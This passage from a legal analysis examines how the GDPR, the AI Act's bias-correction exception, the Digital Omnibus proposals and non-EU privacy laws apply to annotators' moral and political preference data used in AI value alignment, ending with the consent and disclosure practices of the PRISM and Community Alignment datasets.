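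The university can avoid most of these problems by sharing something that contains no personal data, such as a table of how often annotators preferred each answer. A reward model might also qualify, if nobody can learn anything about individual annotators from it. Sharing a model works best when the university built it for its own study. If a company ordered the model as a component for its chatbot, the university would be processing the labels for a commercial purpose from the start, and the exemption would be doubtful.

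### Ethics approval

Approval from an ethics committee does not supply a basis under Article 6 or an exception under Article 9 unless a law gives it that effect, although researchers sometimes treat it as permission to process the data. The committee examines whether a study treats its participants properly. Its approval supports the claim that a project is scientific, and its oversight can be one of the safeguards under Article 89. Sweden has linked ethics approval to the legal grounds for processing by statute, and the EDPB lists the Swedish act on ethical review among the laws intended to support the research exemption.

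A university with a sound legal basis may still need ethics approval, because its own rules, its funder or national law requires it. The ethics committee may also insist that participants agree to take part, even when the university relies on the exemption instead of consent under the GDPR. In that case, the consent form should not tell annotators that their consent is the legal basis for processing their data. They might reasonably conclude that withdrawing consent would oblige the university to delete their labels, which may not be true.

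### Commercial research in the United Kingdom

UK law explicitly allows commercial work to count as scientific research. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, the British version of the regulation, to cover any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial. Technological development also counts if it fits that description.

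This is easier to satisfy than the EDPB's six factors because it does not expressly require independence or publication. An AI company's internal study of how people judge moral dilemmas has a good chance of qualifying. Routine tuning is less likely to qualify, since the company would still have to explain what is scientific about collecting thumbs-up ratings.

The new definition does not by itself lift the ban on processing sensitive data. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate research condition for such data, which requires the processing to be in the public interest. A company studying how to stop chatbots from manipulating voters could make a strong case that it meets this condition, while a company that wants its chatbot to offend fewer customers would have a weaker one. The research safeguards also generally rule out using the data for decisions about particular people, such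 as which annotators get more work.

### The definition under negotiation in Brussels

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the proposed text, which covers "any research which can also support innovation" and gives technological development as an example. The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply it in novel ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

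The Commission's definition leaves out three of the EDPB's factors, namely independence, a systematic method and the sharing of results. A laboratory that kept its alignment findings secret would therefore qualify more easily under the Commission's definition. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls the definition deliberately broad and considers it important for AI development that falls between research and production.

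The member states have moved away from that approach. Their first draft, from early 2026, appeared to remove the definition altogether. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The presidency of the Council of the EU later proposed a principles-based definition, taken partly from the EDPB's guidelines. It restored the requirements of independence, a systematic method and verifiable results, and also required a contribution to the public interest. Routine tuning would be unlikely to qualify as research under that version. The presidency's paper came before the negotiating position of October 2026, so it shows the direction of the talks but not necessarily the wording the states agreed.

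Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, welcomes the progress in the October text but asks for more changes. The association, which represents research funders and research organisations, wants the law to define research by its nature and methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation. It also wants the definition to recognise basic research, exploratory research and replication studies. This matters for work on moral preferences because a study that repeats an old survey to check its findings may produce nothing novel.

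Members of the European Parliament disagree more sharply. According to Wyber, who writes for a group representing researchers and libraries, some amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI can be scientific research, while others would exclude developing and training it. The two members leading the negotiations, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, also disagree. Salla bases her definition of research on the OECD's template for research and development. Kaljurand would limit research to independent work in the public interest and delete the sentence on commercial interests. Other members oppose any definition because they fear it would make lighter obligations easier to claim. Wyber replies that without one, courts and regulators would have to keep deciding case by case what counts as research.

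Other critics have narrower complaints. EARE (2026), an alliance that campaigns for access to research data, points out that the Omnibus would define scientific research differently in the GDPR and in the Data Act. Informatics Europe, an association of computer science departments, wants anyone who uses the research exemptions to make their work reproducible. That would be difficult for a company whose study used a model that outsiders cannot run. Privacy Next, a Brussels organisation, thinks the EDPB should withdraw its draft guidelines until the negotiations end, because they could influence a reform that legislators should decide. The presidency has borrowed from the draft, which suggests that it has already influenced the reform, but regulators also need a working test while the current law applies.

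The exemption would still need a supporting law under any of the proposed definitions of scientific research. A broader definition could widen the exemptions in Germany and Ireland, which apply to scientific research in general. It would help less in the Netherlands, where researchers would still have to ask for consent if they could, and in France, where the exemption would still cover only public research.

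## Do the exceptions written for AI cover value-alignment data?

The ten exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR date from 2016, before developers trained chatbots on human preferences. EU legislators have since adopted one exception designed for AI, Article 4a of the AI Act, which allows companies to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. It came with the Digital Omnibus on AI and has been law since July 2026. A second exception, the proposed Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR, would cover sensitive data that ends up in AI datasets unintentionally. It is part of the other Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation, so developers cannot rely on it yet.

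### Checking a model for bias

The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that develop recruitment software. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models, including ordinary chatbots. The Council approved the change on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

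The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) contains the adopted wording. For an ordinary chatbot, using the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The company must also meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
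- technical limits restrict reuse, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data
- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do

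The recitals call bias detection and correction a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to the exception in Article 9(2)(g). The company still needs a legal basis under Article 6, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) points out.

Checking a model for religious bias can qualify under Article 4a. For example, a recruitment tool that marks down applicants who volunteer at a mosque could lead to discrimination that EU equality law prohibits. Political bias is less straightforward because the equality directive does not cover political belief. However, Article 4a also covers harm to fundamental rights, and the EU Charter prohibits discrimination based on political opinion. Checking whether a chatbot helps one party's supporters write petitions but refuses to help another's would have a good chance of qualifying. If the chatbot's answers on tax merely lean left, the company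 would have to explain whose rights that is likely to harm.

Most tests for bias don't need anyone's sensitive data. A developer can write the same question in the voice of a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist, then compare the model's answers. The three people are invented, so the developer could not claim to need real people's beliefs for the same test.

A developer needs real data to find out whose preferences a model has learned. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 78% of the choices made by annotators without a religion but only 64% of those made by Muslim annotators. The developer could not find that gap without knowing the annotators' religion. The gap would still have to lead to a harm that Article 4a covers, such as the finished chatbot regularly treating Muslims' questions about family life as signs of extremism.

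Strict necessity also limits how much data the developer can use. With the usual statistical settings, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of labels needed from each group is about

n = 7.84 × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 0.14² ≈ 161

The factor 7.84 comes from those two settings. The formula assumes independent labels, but labels from the same annotator tend to resemble each other, so the developer would need somewhat more than it gives. Even so, the developer would struggle to justify asking all 3,000 panel members about their religion.

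The ban on sharing causes a practical problem, because the platform usually knows the annotators while the developer has the model. Article 4a refers to "other parties", whereas the GDPR's term "third party" leaves out processors, so even a vendor working on the developer's behalf might count as another party. The safest course is for the developer to ask annotators about their religion directly, on its own secured system. It could not publish the answers with the dataset or keep them indefinitely to test later models.

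The wider scope was controversial. Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor generally supported the AI omnibus in a joint opinion in January 2026 but warned that some of its measures could undermine fundamental rights. Both bodies called for strict limits on using sensitive data to correct bias, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council's March draft added a strict necessity standard. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report, however, welcomes the wider scope because bias also occurs outside high-risk systems.

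### Training a model towards chosen values

A developer could argue that alignment is itself bias correction, because human preferences help to remove prejudices that a model picks up from internet text. This is sometimes a fair description. If tests show that a model tends to portray Muslims as violent, labels that favour fairer answers would help correct a bias of the kind Article 4a covers. But the developer can usually get those labels from annotators who follow written guidelines, and can store the labels without annotator identifiers. It would then not strictly need data that reveals the annotators' own beliefs.

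Teaching a model how to discuss assisted dying is harder to describe as correcting a bias. People disagree about the right answer, and the developer is choosing how the model should respond to that disagreement. If every such choice counted as correcting a bias, developers could use Article 4a to make a model either more or less favourable to assisted dying. Nothing in the adopted text suggests that legislators wanted the exception to reach that far.

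Article 4a is most likely to cover a value dataset when the data comes from people the original panel left out. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot treats religious users worse and traces the problem to a panel with hardly any religious members. Article 4a might then allow the developer to ask about religion in order to recruit religious annotators, and perhaps to use their labels to correct the bias. The developer could not keep those labels permanently to train new products, because it must delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

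### An exception for leftover data

The Commission's proposed Article 9(2)(k) addresses a different problem, which is that large training sets almost inevitably contain some sensitive data, and a strict reading of Article 9 could make training on them unlawful. The Commission wants to avoid hindering AI development disproportionately. Its exception would apply to developing and operating AI, subject to duties that ztfr.eu describes. The developer would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and erase any that gets in anyway. If erasing it would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

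According to a presidency note from the Council of the EU, the Commission intended the exception for a controller that "does not aim to process special categories of personal data". The accompanying recital also excludes cases where the sensitive data is necessary for the purpose of the processing. A controller that needs the data for that purpose has to use one of the existing exceptions or another EU law, such as the rules on bias correction.

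In their position of 21 October 2026, the member states kept the exception but narrowed it. As Cornelißen describes the text, sensitive data may be present in training data only as an incidental residue, and companies may not collect it deliberately. They must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

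Council drafts from earlier in 2026 show how demanding these duties could become. According to ztfr.eu, developers could keep the data only if deleting it was impossible or manifestly disproportionate. They would also have to check regularly that their safeguards worked and document the results throughout the system's life. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, gives filtering during collection as an example of a suitable measure. It mentions the need to re-engineer a model as a possible reason for not removing data the model has memorised.

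### Is a moral judgment ever a leftover?

An exception for residual sensitive data suits some kinds of alignment data much better than others. The table applies the proposal to five cases, assuming the people concerned are identifiable and the data reveals a protected belief.

| Data | Would the proposed exception cover it? |
|---|---|
| A comment on a spreadsheet formula that mentions the annotator's church | Yes, if the developer tried to avoid such comments and deletes those it finds |
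| A column with each annotator's religion | No |
| Labels on abortion and assisted dying, linked by an annotator identifier | Probably not |
| A mention of keeping kosher that a chat filter missed | Possibly |
| Chats selected because they discuss moral questions | Probably not |

For linked labels, the developer's best argument is that it wants to know which answer is better, not what the annotators believe. This argument cannot keep the data out of Article 9, because the CJEU held in Meta v Bundeskartellamt that the controller's purpose does not affect whether data is sensitive. But it could help bring the data within the proposed exception, which depends on what the controller is trying to collect and what it needs.

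It is still a weak defence for a dataset about moral questions. When annotator A-20417 prefers the answer opposing assisted dying, the same click is both the training signal and evidence of a belief, so the developer cannot delete the evidence and keep the signal. By contrast, deleting a comment about someone's church from a spreadsheet dataset would not make that dataset less useful. A reasonable test of whether sensitive data is left over is whether the dataset would still serve its purpose without it.

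An annotator identifier links all the labels one person gives. If the developer needs these linked histories to learn individual moral views, the sensitive data is part of its purpose. If it doesn't need them, it could have avoided them by dropping the identifier. A developer that keeps the identifier briefly to detect careless work has a better argument, because it needs to know which labels came from the same person, not what they reveal about that person's beliefs. That argument weakens once the checks are finished.

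The duty to shield data also fits preference labels badly. The June draft would prevent developers from using leftover sensitive data "to infer outputs", but developers collect labels to influence outputs. The Commission's version is easier to satisfy if it requires only that the sensitive information does not appear in an answer, because an ordinary reward model will not output A-20417's opinion on assisted dying. But even this version applies only after the developer has tried to avoid the data and found that removing it would take too much effort, and deleting rows from a table of labels takes very little effort.

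A filtered chat log seems much closer to the problem the Commission had in mind. Under current law, even one disclosure the filter misses could bring the whole log under the ban. The proposed exception would let the developer train on the log if the developer had filtered it properly and removed any further disclosures it found. The exception could also cover what users write about friends and relatives, for whom users cannot consent.

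However, a recital in the June draft could exclude chat logs altogether. Under it, the exception should not cover sensitive data "directly acquired by or provided to the AI system" during deployment. This might refer only to the chatbot's use of a message to produce an answer, in which case copying the message into a training set later would still count as development. Or it might exclude anything users type, whatever the company does with it afterwards. The wording seems to identify the data by its origin, which favours the wider exclusion. On that reading, the exception would mainly help developers that collect text from the web. The recital dates from four months before the member states agreed their position, and negotiators may still change or drop it.

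The way a developer selects conversations can also turn incidental data into deliberately collected data. If a company tries to remove every chat about religion and misses a few, the remaining data is incidental. But if it searches its logs for chats about abortion to learn which moral answers users prefer, it is deliberately collecting people's views. The exception would therefore be most useful for the conversations that contribute least to value alignment.

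### A rule on legitimate interest

The Digital Omnibus would also state that developers can rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data for AI. The Commission proposed this in a new Article 88c, with safeguards including data minimisation, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. Under one recital reproduced in the Council's June draft, the aim of ensuring "accurate and safe outputs" for a beneficial use weighs in the developer's favour. A company training a chatbot to handle suicide or religious conflict carefully could use that recital to support its claim of legitimate interest.

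In April 2026, the member states still opposed the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By June, the compromise text had removed it and moved much of the rest of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, as Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The October position restored the article as Article 88bis.

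noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy organisation Max Schrems founded, argues that the October text would automatically give companies an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. Cornelißen writes that companies must still weigh their interest against those of the people concerned, because Article 6(1)(f) requires it. Cornelißen's reading is more convincing, since an article that refers to that legal basis would normally include its conditions. But noyb makes a good point about the safeguards. The text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and the general duties in Article 24, which the GDPR already contains. noyb describes the Article 21 right as an opt-out in specific cases, which would make it weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed.

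This disagreement matters for moral preference data only under Article 6, because even on noyb's reading, Article 88bis would not lift the ban in Article 9.

### Supporters and critics

The Commission presents the reform as a way to improve competitiveness while preserving existing protection. In their joint opinion of February 2026 on the GDPR proposals, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the article on legitimate interest, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If legislators kept it, they wanted clear rules on the balancing assessment and the right to object, as well as greater transparency. They also asked for clarity on the scope of the exception for leftover data. The Council's wording partly clarifies this, but a developer and a regulator could still disagree about whether beliefs revealed by a preference label are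 incidental.

In its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected to giving AI its own exception, warning that this could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality and fragment the law. For example, a polling company and an AI developer running moral surveys might both find unwanted remarks about religion in the free-text answers, but only the developer could use the new exception.

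noyb's objections go further. It complains that the rule on legitimate interest would reach people who have never used an AI company's products, as well as messages they wrote decades ago. It also expects American companies to benefit most, because few European firms have as much data or capital. Supporters of the rule see an advantage for Europe. CERRE argues that naming legitimate interest in the law removes uncertainty that has held back European AI development, though it warns that other parts of the Omnibus could create new uncertainty.

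Business groups mostly worried that the member states were weakening the reform. The employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv wrote in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in completely the wrong direction. On 24 June 2026, FEDMA's joint industry statement *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) urged the Council not to sacrifice competitiveness for speed. The Council postponed its decision that month after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The industry association AAVIT and the European trade body DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the delay, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). These statements all preceded the October agreement, which gave industry back the article on legitimate interest.

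### Where the proposal stands

*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that national ambassadors failed to agree on a position on 7 October 2026 but succeeded two weeks later. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. The two accounts may be compatible, because Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets and cookies.

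Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after Parliament adopts its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that it largely preserves an earlier draft's safeguards for people's data rights. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that noyb classified 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy.

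The Council announced that its Irish presidency would lead the talks, but Ireland's term ends in December 2026. If Parliament keeps to its timetable, Lithuania will lead them instead, after taking over the presidency in January. EU leaders had called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, but this one will miss that deadline.

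## What applies outside the European Union?

A laboratory in California can pay people in Nairobi and Lisbon to judge the same pair of answers. The GDPR protects some annotators outside the EU and may not protect some inside it. Where it doesn't apply, local law may treat a view on abortion as sensitive data or as ordinary personal data.

### Where the GDPR reaches

A controller established in the EU must follow the GDPR wherever its annotators live. The consultation draft of the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2018) gives the example of a French company whose car-sharing app is available only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. The company handles the data in France, so the GDPR protects its customers. A French AI company that collects moral judgments in Nairobi likewise needs an Article 9 exception for its Kenyan annotators.

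A foreign company can also have an establishment in the EU, and under the draft a single employee or agent may sometimes be enough. But having an employee in the EU does not by itself trigger the GDPR, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB Adopts Final Version of Guidelines on Territorial Scope of the GDPR* explains. The company's processing must also take place in the context of the establishment's activities.

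Another of the draft's examples is a Chinese online shop whose Berlin office runs its European marketing. The shop's data processing is covered because the marketing helps make the shop profitable. A US laboratory with a sales office in Paris would probably be covered likewise for its European users' chats. Labels from Kenya are a harder case. They improve the model that the Paris office sells, but the EDPB warns against treating any link to an EU office, however remote, as sufficient.

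Hiring a European vendor does not bring a foreign laboratory under the GDPR. The final *Guidelines 3/2018*, adopted in 2019, discuss a Mexican retailer that uses a Spanish processor for data on its Mexican customers. The processor must follow the GDPR's rules for processors, including those on security and transfers abroad, but the retailer does not become subject to the regulation. The same would apply to a US laboratory with a labelling vendor in Romania, unless the laboratory is covered for some other reason.

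One such reason is Article 3(2), which applies to companies with no establishment in the EU. It covers data about people in the EU if the processing relates to offering them goods or services, or to monitoring their behaviour there. It most clearly covers users of a chatbot that the company evidently intends to offer in the EU, for example by advertising there or charging in euros. The chatbot can also be free. Thomas Helbing's *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)* explains that the rule depends on where people are, not on their nationality. A German who uses the chatbot while living in Nairobi is outside Article 3(2).

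### Annotators paid from abroad

Suppose an annotator who lives in Portugal works directly for a US laboratory with no European office. The laboratory isn't obviously offering the annotator a service, because the annotator is the one doing the work.

The examples in the EDPB's guidelines support this view. A company in Monaco that processes the data of French and Italian residents to pay their salaries is neither offering them a service nor monitoring them. The EDPB reaches a similar conclusion about a US company that reimburses its employees' expenses on a trip to Europe. If the laboratory also sells its chatbot to other people in Portugal, that does not seem to be enough to trigger Article 3(2)(a), which refers to services offered to the people whose data the company processes.

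A labelling platform is in a different position because it offers workers access to paid tasks. If it recruits in Portuguese and pays in euros, it is probably offering a service to people in the EU, and the GDPR would then apply to the platform's own processing. The same argument might apply to a laboratory that runs its own public labelling site.

Annotators have a better argument against the laboratory itself under the monitoring rule. The EDPB's examples of monitoring include "market surveys and other behavioural studies based on individual profiles", and Recital 24 mentions profiling to analyse or predict someone's preferences and attitudes. A reward model that takes the annotator's identifier as an input does roughly this kind of profiling.

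The laboratory could reply that Recital 24 concerns tracking people online, and that A-20417 is knowingly answering questions for pay. The EDPB also says that collecting or analysing data online does not automatically count as monitoring, and it considers the controller's purpose and any later profiling. A laboratory that pools its labels and drops the identifiers is therefore probably outside Article 3(2), while one that studies how each annotator's moral views fit together is probably inside it. No CJEU judgment discussed here decides this question.

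Whether the GDPR applies to a foreign laboratory can thus depend on the controller's purpose, although that purpose cannot take data out of Article 9 once the GDPR applies. The EDPB assesses each activity separately, so the same laboratory may be covered for its chat logs but not for its labels. A laboratory covered only by Article 3(2) generally has to appoint a representative in the EU. It also cannot deal with a single lead regulator, as companies established in the EU can.

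### What other laws list

Many other countries have lists of sensitive data, but the lists cover beliefs differently. The table compares California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and other US state laws with the main data protection laws of Brazil, China, South Korea, Switzerland and India. It also includes Kenya, which appears in the worked example below.

| Jurisdiction | Political opinion listed? | Philosophical belief listed? | Do inferences count? | What the listing triggers |
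|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Yes | Probably, if the data "reveals" the belief | A risk assessment, and a right to limit some uses |
| Most other US states | No | No, only religious beliefs | Expressly in Colorado, less clear elsewhere | Usually consent |
| Brazil | Yes | Only membership of a philosophical organisation | Yes, if the processing could harm the person | Specific consent or another ground from a closed list |
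| China | No | No, only religious beliefs | Not mentioned, but the definition is open-ended | Strict necessity, separate consent and an impact assessment |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, as "ideology" or "belief" | Yes, in the regulator's practice | Separate consent or permission in a statute |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Limits on disclosure, and express consent where consent is needed |
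| India | No | No | No list for them to fall under | Nothing specific to beliefs |
| Kenya | No | Yes, as "conscience" or "belief" | Probably, if the data reveals the belief | Consent and safeguards for processing abroad |

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's categories, though its regulator says in guidance that it considers how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately.

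The question about which party's tax plan is fairer is the clearest case of collecting sensitive data under the GDPR. The answers also fall into a listed category of sensitive data in Brazil, South Korea and Switzerland, but not in California, China, India or Kenya.

### California and the other US states

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. Byte Back (2026) counted 24 states with their own laws in June 2026, up from 20 at the start of the year. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), the laws in Louisiana and Oklahoma take effect on 1 January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028. Vermont's law will require companies to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal information to train large language models.

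For annotators, the main difference between these laws is whether they cover people at work. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that all four new laws exclude data processed in employment and business-to-business contexts. California's is the only comprehensive state law that covers employees, job applicants and independent contractors, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CCPA Employee Data Rulemaking Could Reshape Employer Privacy Compliance in California* (2026). In most states, therefore, a chatbot user who mentions her church has more protection than an annotator paid to give her views on abortion.

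California's law applies to for-profit businesses that do business in the state and meet one of three thresholds. The first is annual revenue of at least $26.625 million, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, which a large AI developer will easily exceed. Nonprofits and government bodies are generally exempt, so most universities are too. The agency counts inferences about someone's preferences and characteristics as personal information.

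The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define sensitive personal information to include data that "reveals" religious or philosophical beliefs. People can tell a business to limit its use of such data, and the business has 15 business days to comply. This right does not apply if the business collects or processes the data without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. In California, a developer that only wants to know which answer is better can therefore argue that it has no such purpose, a defence the CJEU rejected in Meta v Bundeskartellamt. The developer would lose that defence if it estimated each annotator's religion to balance the panel, though it might still argue that it qualifies for a separate exception for improving its own product.

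The duty to assess risks is harder to avoid. A business must carry out a risk assessment before it starts processing sensitive personal information. For workers' data, the only exception covers administrative tasks such as paying wages and providing benefits. The assessment must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits and state a purpose more specific than "to improve our services". For projects that began before 2026 and are still running, the deadline is 31 December 2027.

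Chat logs are not automatically sensitive in California. The contents of emails and text messages count as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, as a chatbot company arguably is. A message that reveals a religious belief is still sensitive. The company must also use the data in ways users reasonably expect. Under the regulations, using data from a cloud storage service to develop an unrelated facial recognition product has a weak link to those expectations. Improving the chatbot a user wrote to is much closer to the original purpose.

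Most other states follow Virginia's model, which lists religious beliefs as sensitive and usually requires consent to process data that reveals them. Oklahoma's list, as Free State Foundation (2026) summarises it, includes religious beliefs but neither philosophical beliefs nor political opinions. Colorado requires consent, with narrow exceptions, when a company uses an inference from personal data to indicate someone's religious beliefs. This is narrower than the CJEU's approach, which covers data from which someone could deduce those beliefs, even if the company has not done so.

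Many of these laws also exempt research on human subjects that follows federal ethics rules. This exemption would often cover a university survey of moral views, but it would not cover a company's routine labelling. California's equivalent exemption covers only biomedical research.

Some US states now restrict the sale of sensitive data even if people consent. Venable reports that New Jersey has banned anyone from selling sensitive data since 30 June 2026, which could affect a company that sells survey answers or chat logs along with users' religions. California's legislature passed a similar ban, AB 1542, but the governor vetoed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

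### Brazil, China, South Korea, Switzerland and India

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 comes closest to the GDPR in how it treats inferences. Article 11 applies the law's rules on sensitive data to any processing that reveals such data and could harm the person. Sensitive data includes political opinions and religious convictions, but the law mentions philosophy only in connection with membership of a philosophical organisation. A view on whether abortion should be legal would probably count as a political opinion, while a view on whether abortion is wrong might not be covered unless it revealed the person's religion. As in the EU, legitimate interest is not a sufficient legal basis for processing sensitive data. The Brazilian law also applies to data collected from people in Brazil, so it covers a foreign laboratory that collects data from annotators there, even if the laboratory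 offers them no service.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 defines sensitive information as data whose leak or misuse could easily injure someone's dignity or endanger their safety or property. It lists religious belief as an example, but not political or philosophical views. A regulator could still apply the general definition to those views, since exposing someone's political opinions can endanger them. A developer that asks Chinese annotators for their religion must explain why it needs the information and normally must obtain separate consent. It must meet further requirements to send the answers abroad.

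South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has the widest list of the five for moral views. Article 23 covers ideology, belief, political opinions and membership of a political party, and bans processing such data without separate consent or permission in a statute. The Korean regulator has applied the article to data about behaviour. In November 2024 it fined Meta about 21.6 billion won, partly for using sensitive data without proper consent. Meta had analysed which pages users liked and which advertisements they clicked, and created advertising topics on subjects such as particular religions. Storing an estimate of an annotator's politics would be hard to distinguish from what Meta did.

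Switzerland's Federal Act on Data Protection covers religious, philosophical and political "views or activities". The word "views" suggests a lower threshold than "convictions", so a single moral stance may be easier to bring under the Swiss law than under the German text of the GDPR. But a private company does not need an exception to collect sensitive data, as it would under the GDPR, as long as it follows the Swiss act's general principles. It does need a justification, such as consent or an overriding interest, to disclose the data to third parties. A Swiss developer could therefore find it much easier to train on its labels than to publish them.

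India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no category of sensitive data. Once its main duties apply, a company will need consent or one of the act's listed legitimate uses to process a person's view on abortion, just as it will for a delivery address. The government can consider the sensitivity of data when deciding which companies should have extra duties. The rules published in November 2025 delayed the main duties by 18 months, until May 2027. Until then, India's older rules on sensitive data cover data such as passwords, finances and health, but not religion or politics.

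### One project in three places

Suppose a US laboratory with annual revenue of $200 million does business in California but has no European office. It pays 300 people, 100 each in California, Kenya and Germany, to compare 40 pairs of answers about abortion. The laboratory recruits these people itself and stores their labels under annotator identifiers.

The Californians are covered even if they are independent contractors. Forty linked choices on abortion may well reveal a philosophical or religious belief, so the laboratory should complete a risk assessment before it starts. It must also tell the workers what it collects and why, and they can generally ask to see or delete their data. It doesn't need their consent merely because the data is sensitive. Enforcement is realistic, since the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) began its first formal audit in July to check whether gig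 economy platforms respect workers' privacy rights.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to foreign controllers that process data about people located in Kenya, even if they don't offer those people anything. Its list of sensitive data includes "conscience" and "belief", which fit a view on abortion well. Under section 49, sensitive data may be processed outside Kenya only with the person's consent and appropriate safeguards, so the laboratory has to ask the Kenyans for consent that it doesn't need from the Californians. Kenya's regulator may find it difficult to enforce a penalty against a company with no office there, but it could act more easily against a local vendor.

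Whether the GDPR applies to the laboratory's handling of the Germans' data depends on what it does with the identifiers. If it uses them to model each person's moral views, it is probably monitoring their behaviour, in which case the GDPR applies in full and the laboratory will most likely need explicit consent under Article 9. If it uses them only to pay people and remove careless work, it has a reasonable argument that the GDPR does not apply to it. The German annotators could then have less protection against the laboratory than the Kenyans.

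If the laboratory instead opened an office in Munich and ran the project from there, the GDPR would cover all 300 annotators. The Californian and Kenyan rules would still apply.

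## How should a value-alignment dataset be built under these rules?

Four well-known projects have asked members of the public how a chatbot should handle questions about values. They recorded different amounts of information about each person, and that amount largely determines how hard it is to comply with Article 9.

### What four projects recorded

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, contains unusually detailed profiles of its participants. The team recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023, who came from 75 countries and lived in 38. Each completed a survey, then talked to several of 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Participants had agreed to raise something controversial or reflective of their values in about 61% of the conversations, so abortion, immigration and religion came up often.

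The survey asked for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status and a short description of core beliefs. Participants described their religion in their own words and gave 137 different answers. The published files include these answers and a code that links them to everything the participant wrote and rated. The religion answers are special category data from the start, and many of the descriptions of core beliefs probably are too. Records on *PRISM Alignment*, a page on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, also include time stamps accurate to the second, which could help someone identify a worker's records if they know when that worker took part.

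An Oxford ethics committee approved the project, and the researchers published their consent form. In it, they told participants that the project would collect their religion and release pseudonymised data publicly. Every demographic question had a "Prefer not to say" option. The EDPB's guidance does not bind a British university, but an EU developer would need to change the form before using it. Participants ticked one box to agree both to take part and to the use of their personal data, and the researchers did not warn them in the form that ratings could reveal beliefs. The stated use was research, but the CC BY 4.0 licence for the human-written text also permits commercial use.

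The form let people withdraw their data for 14 days. The dataset's terms also provide for removing the data of anyone who asks later, within 30 days of verifying their identity. Neither withdrawal nor removal deletes copies that others have already downloaded. The terms forbid re-identification, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a risk of it remains.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, Brazil, India, France and Italy (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The project also recorded their age, gender, education, ethnicity and political orientation. About 58% of the French annotators and 51% of the Italians placed themselves on a left-right scale, so the project holds a stated political opinion for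 roughly 560 people in the EU.

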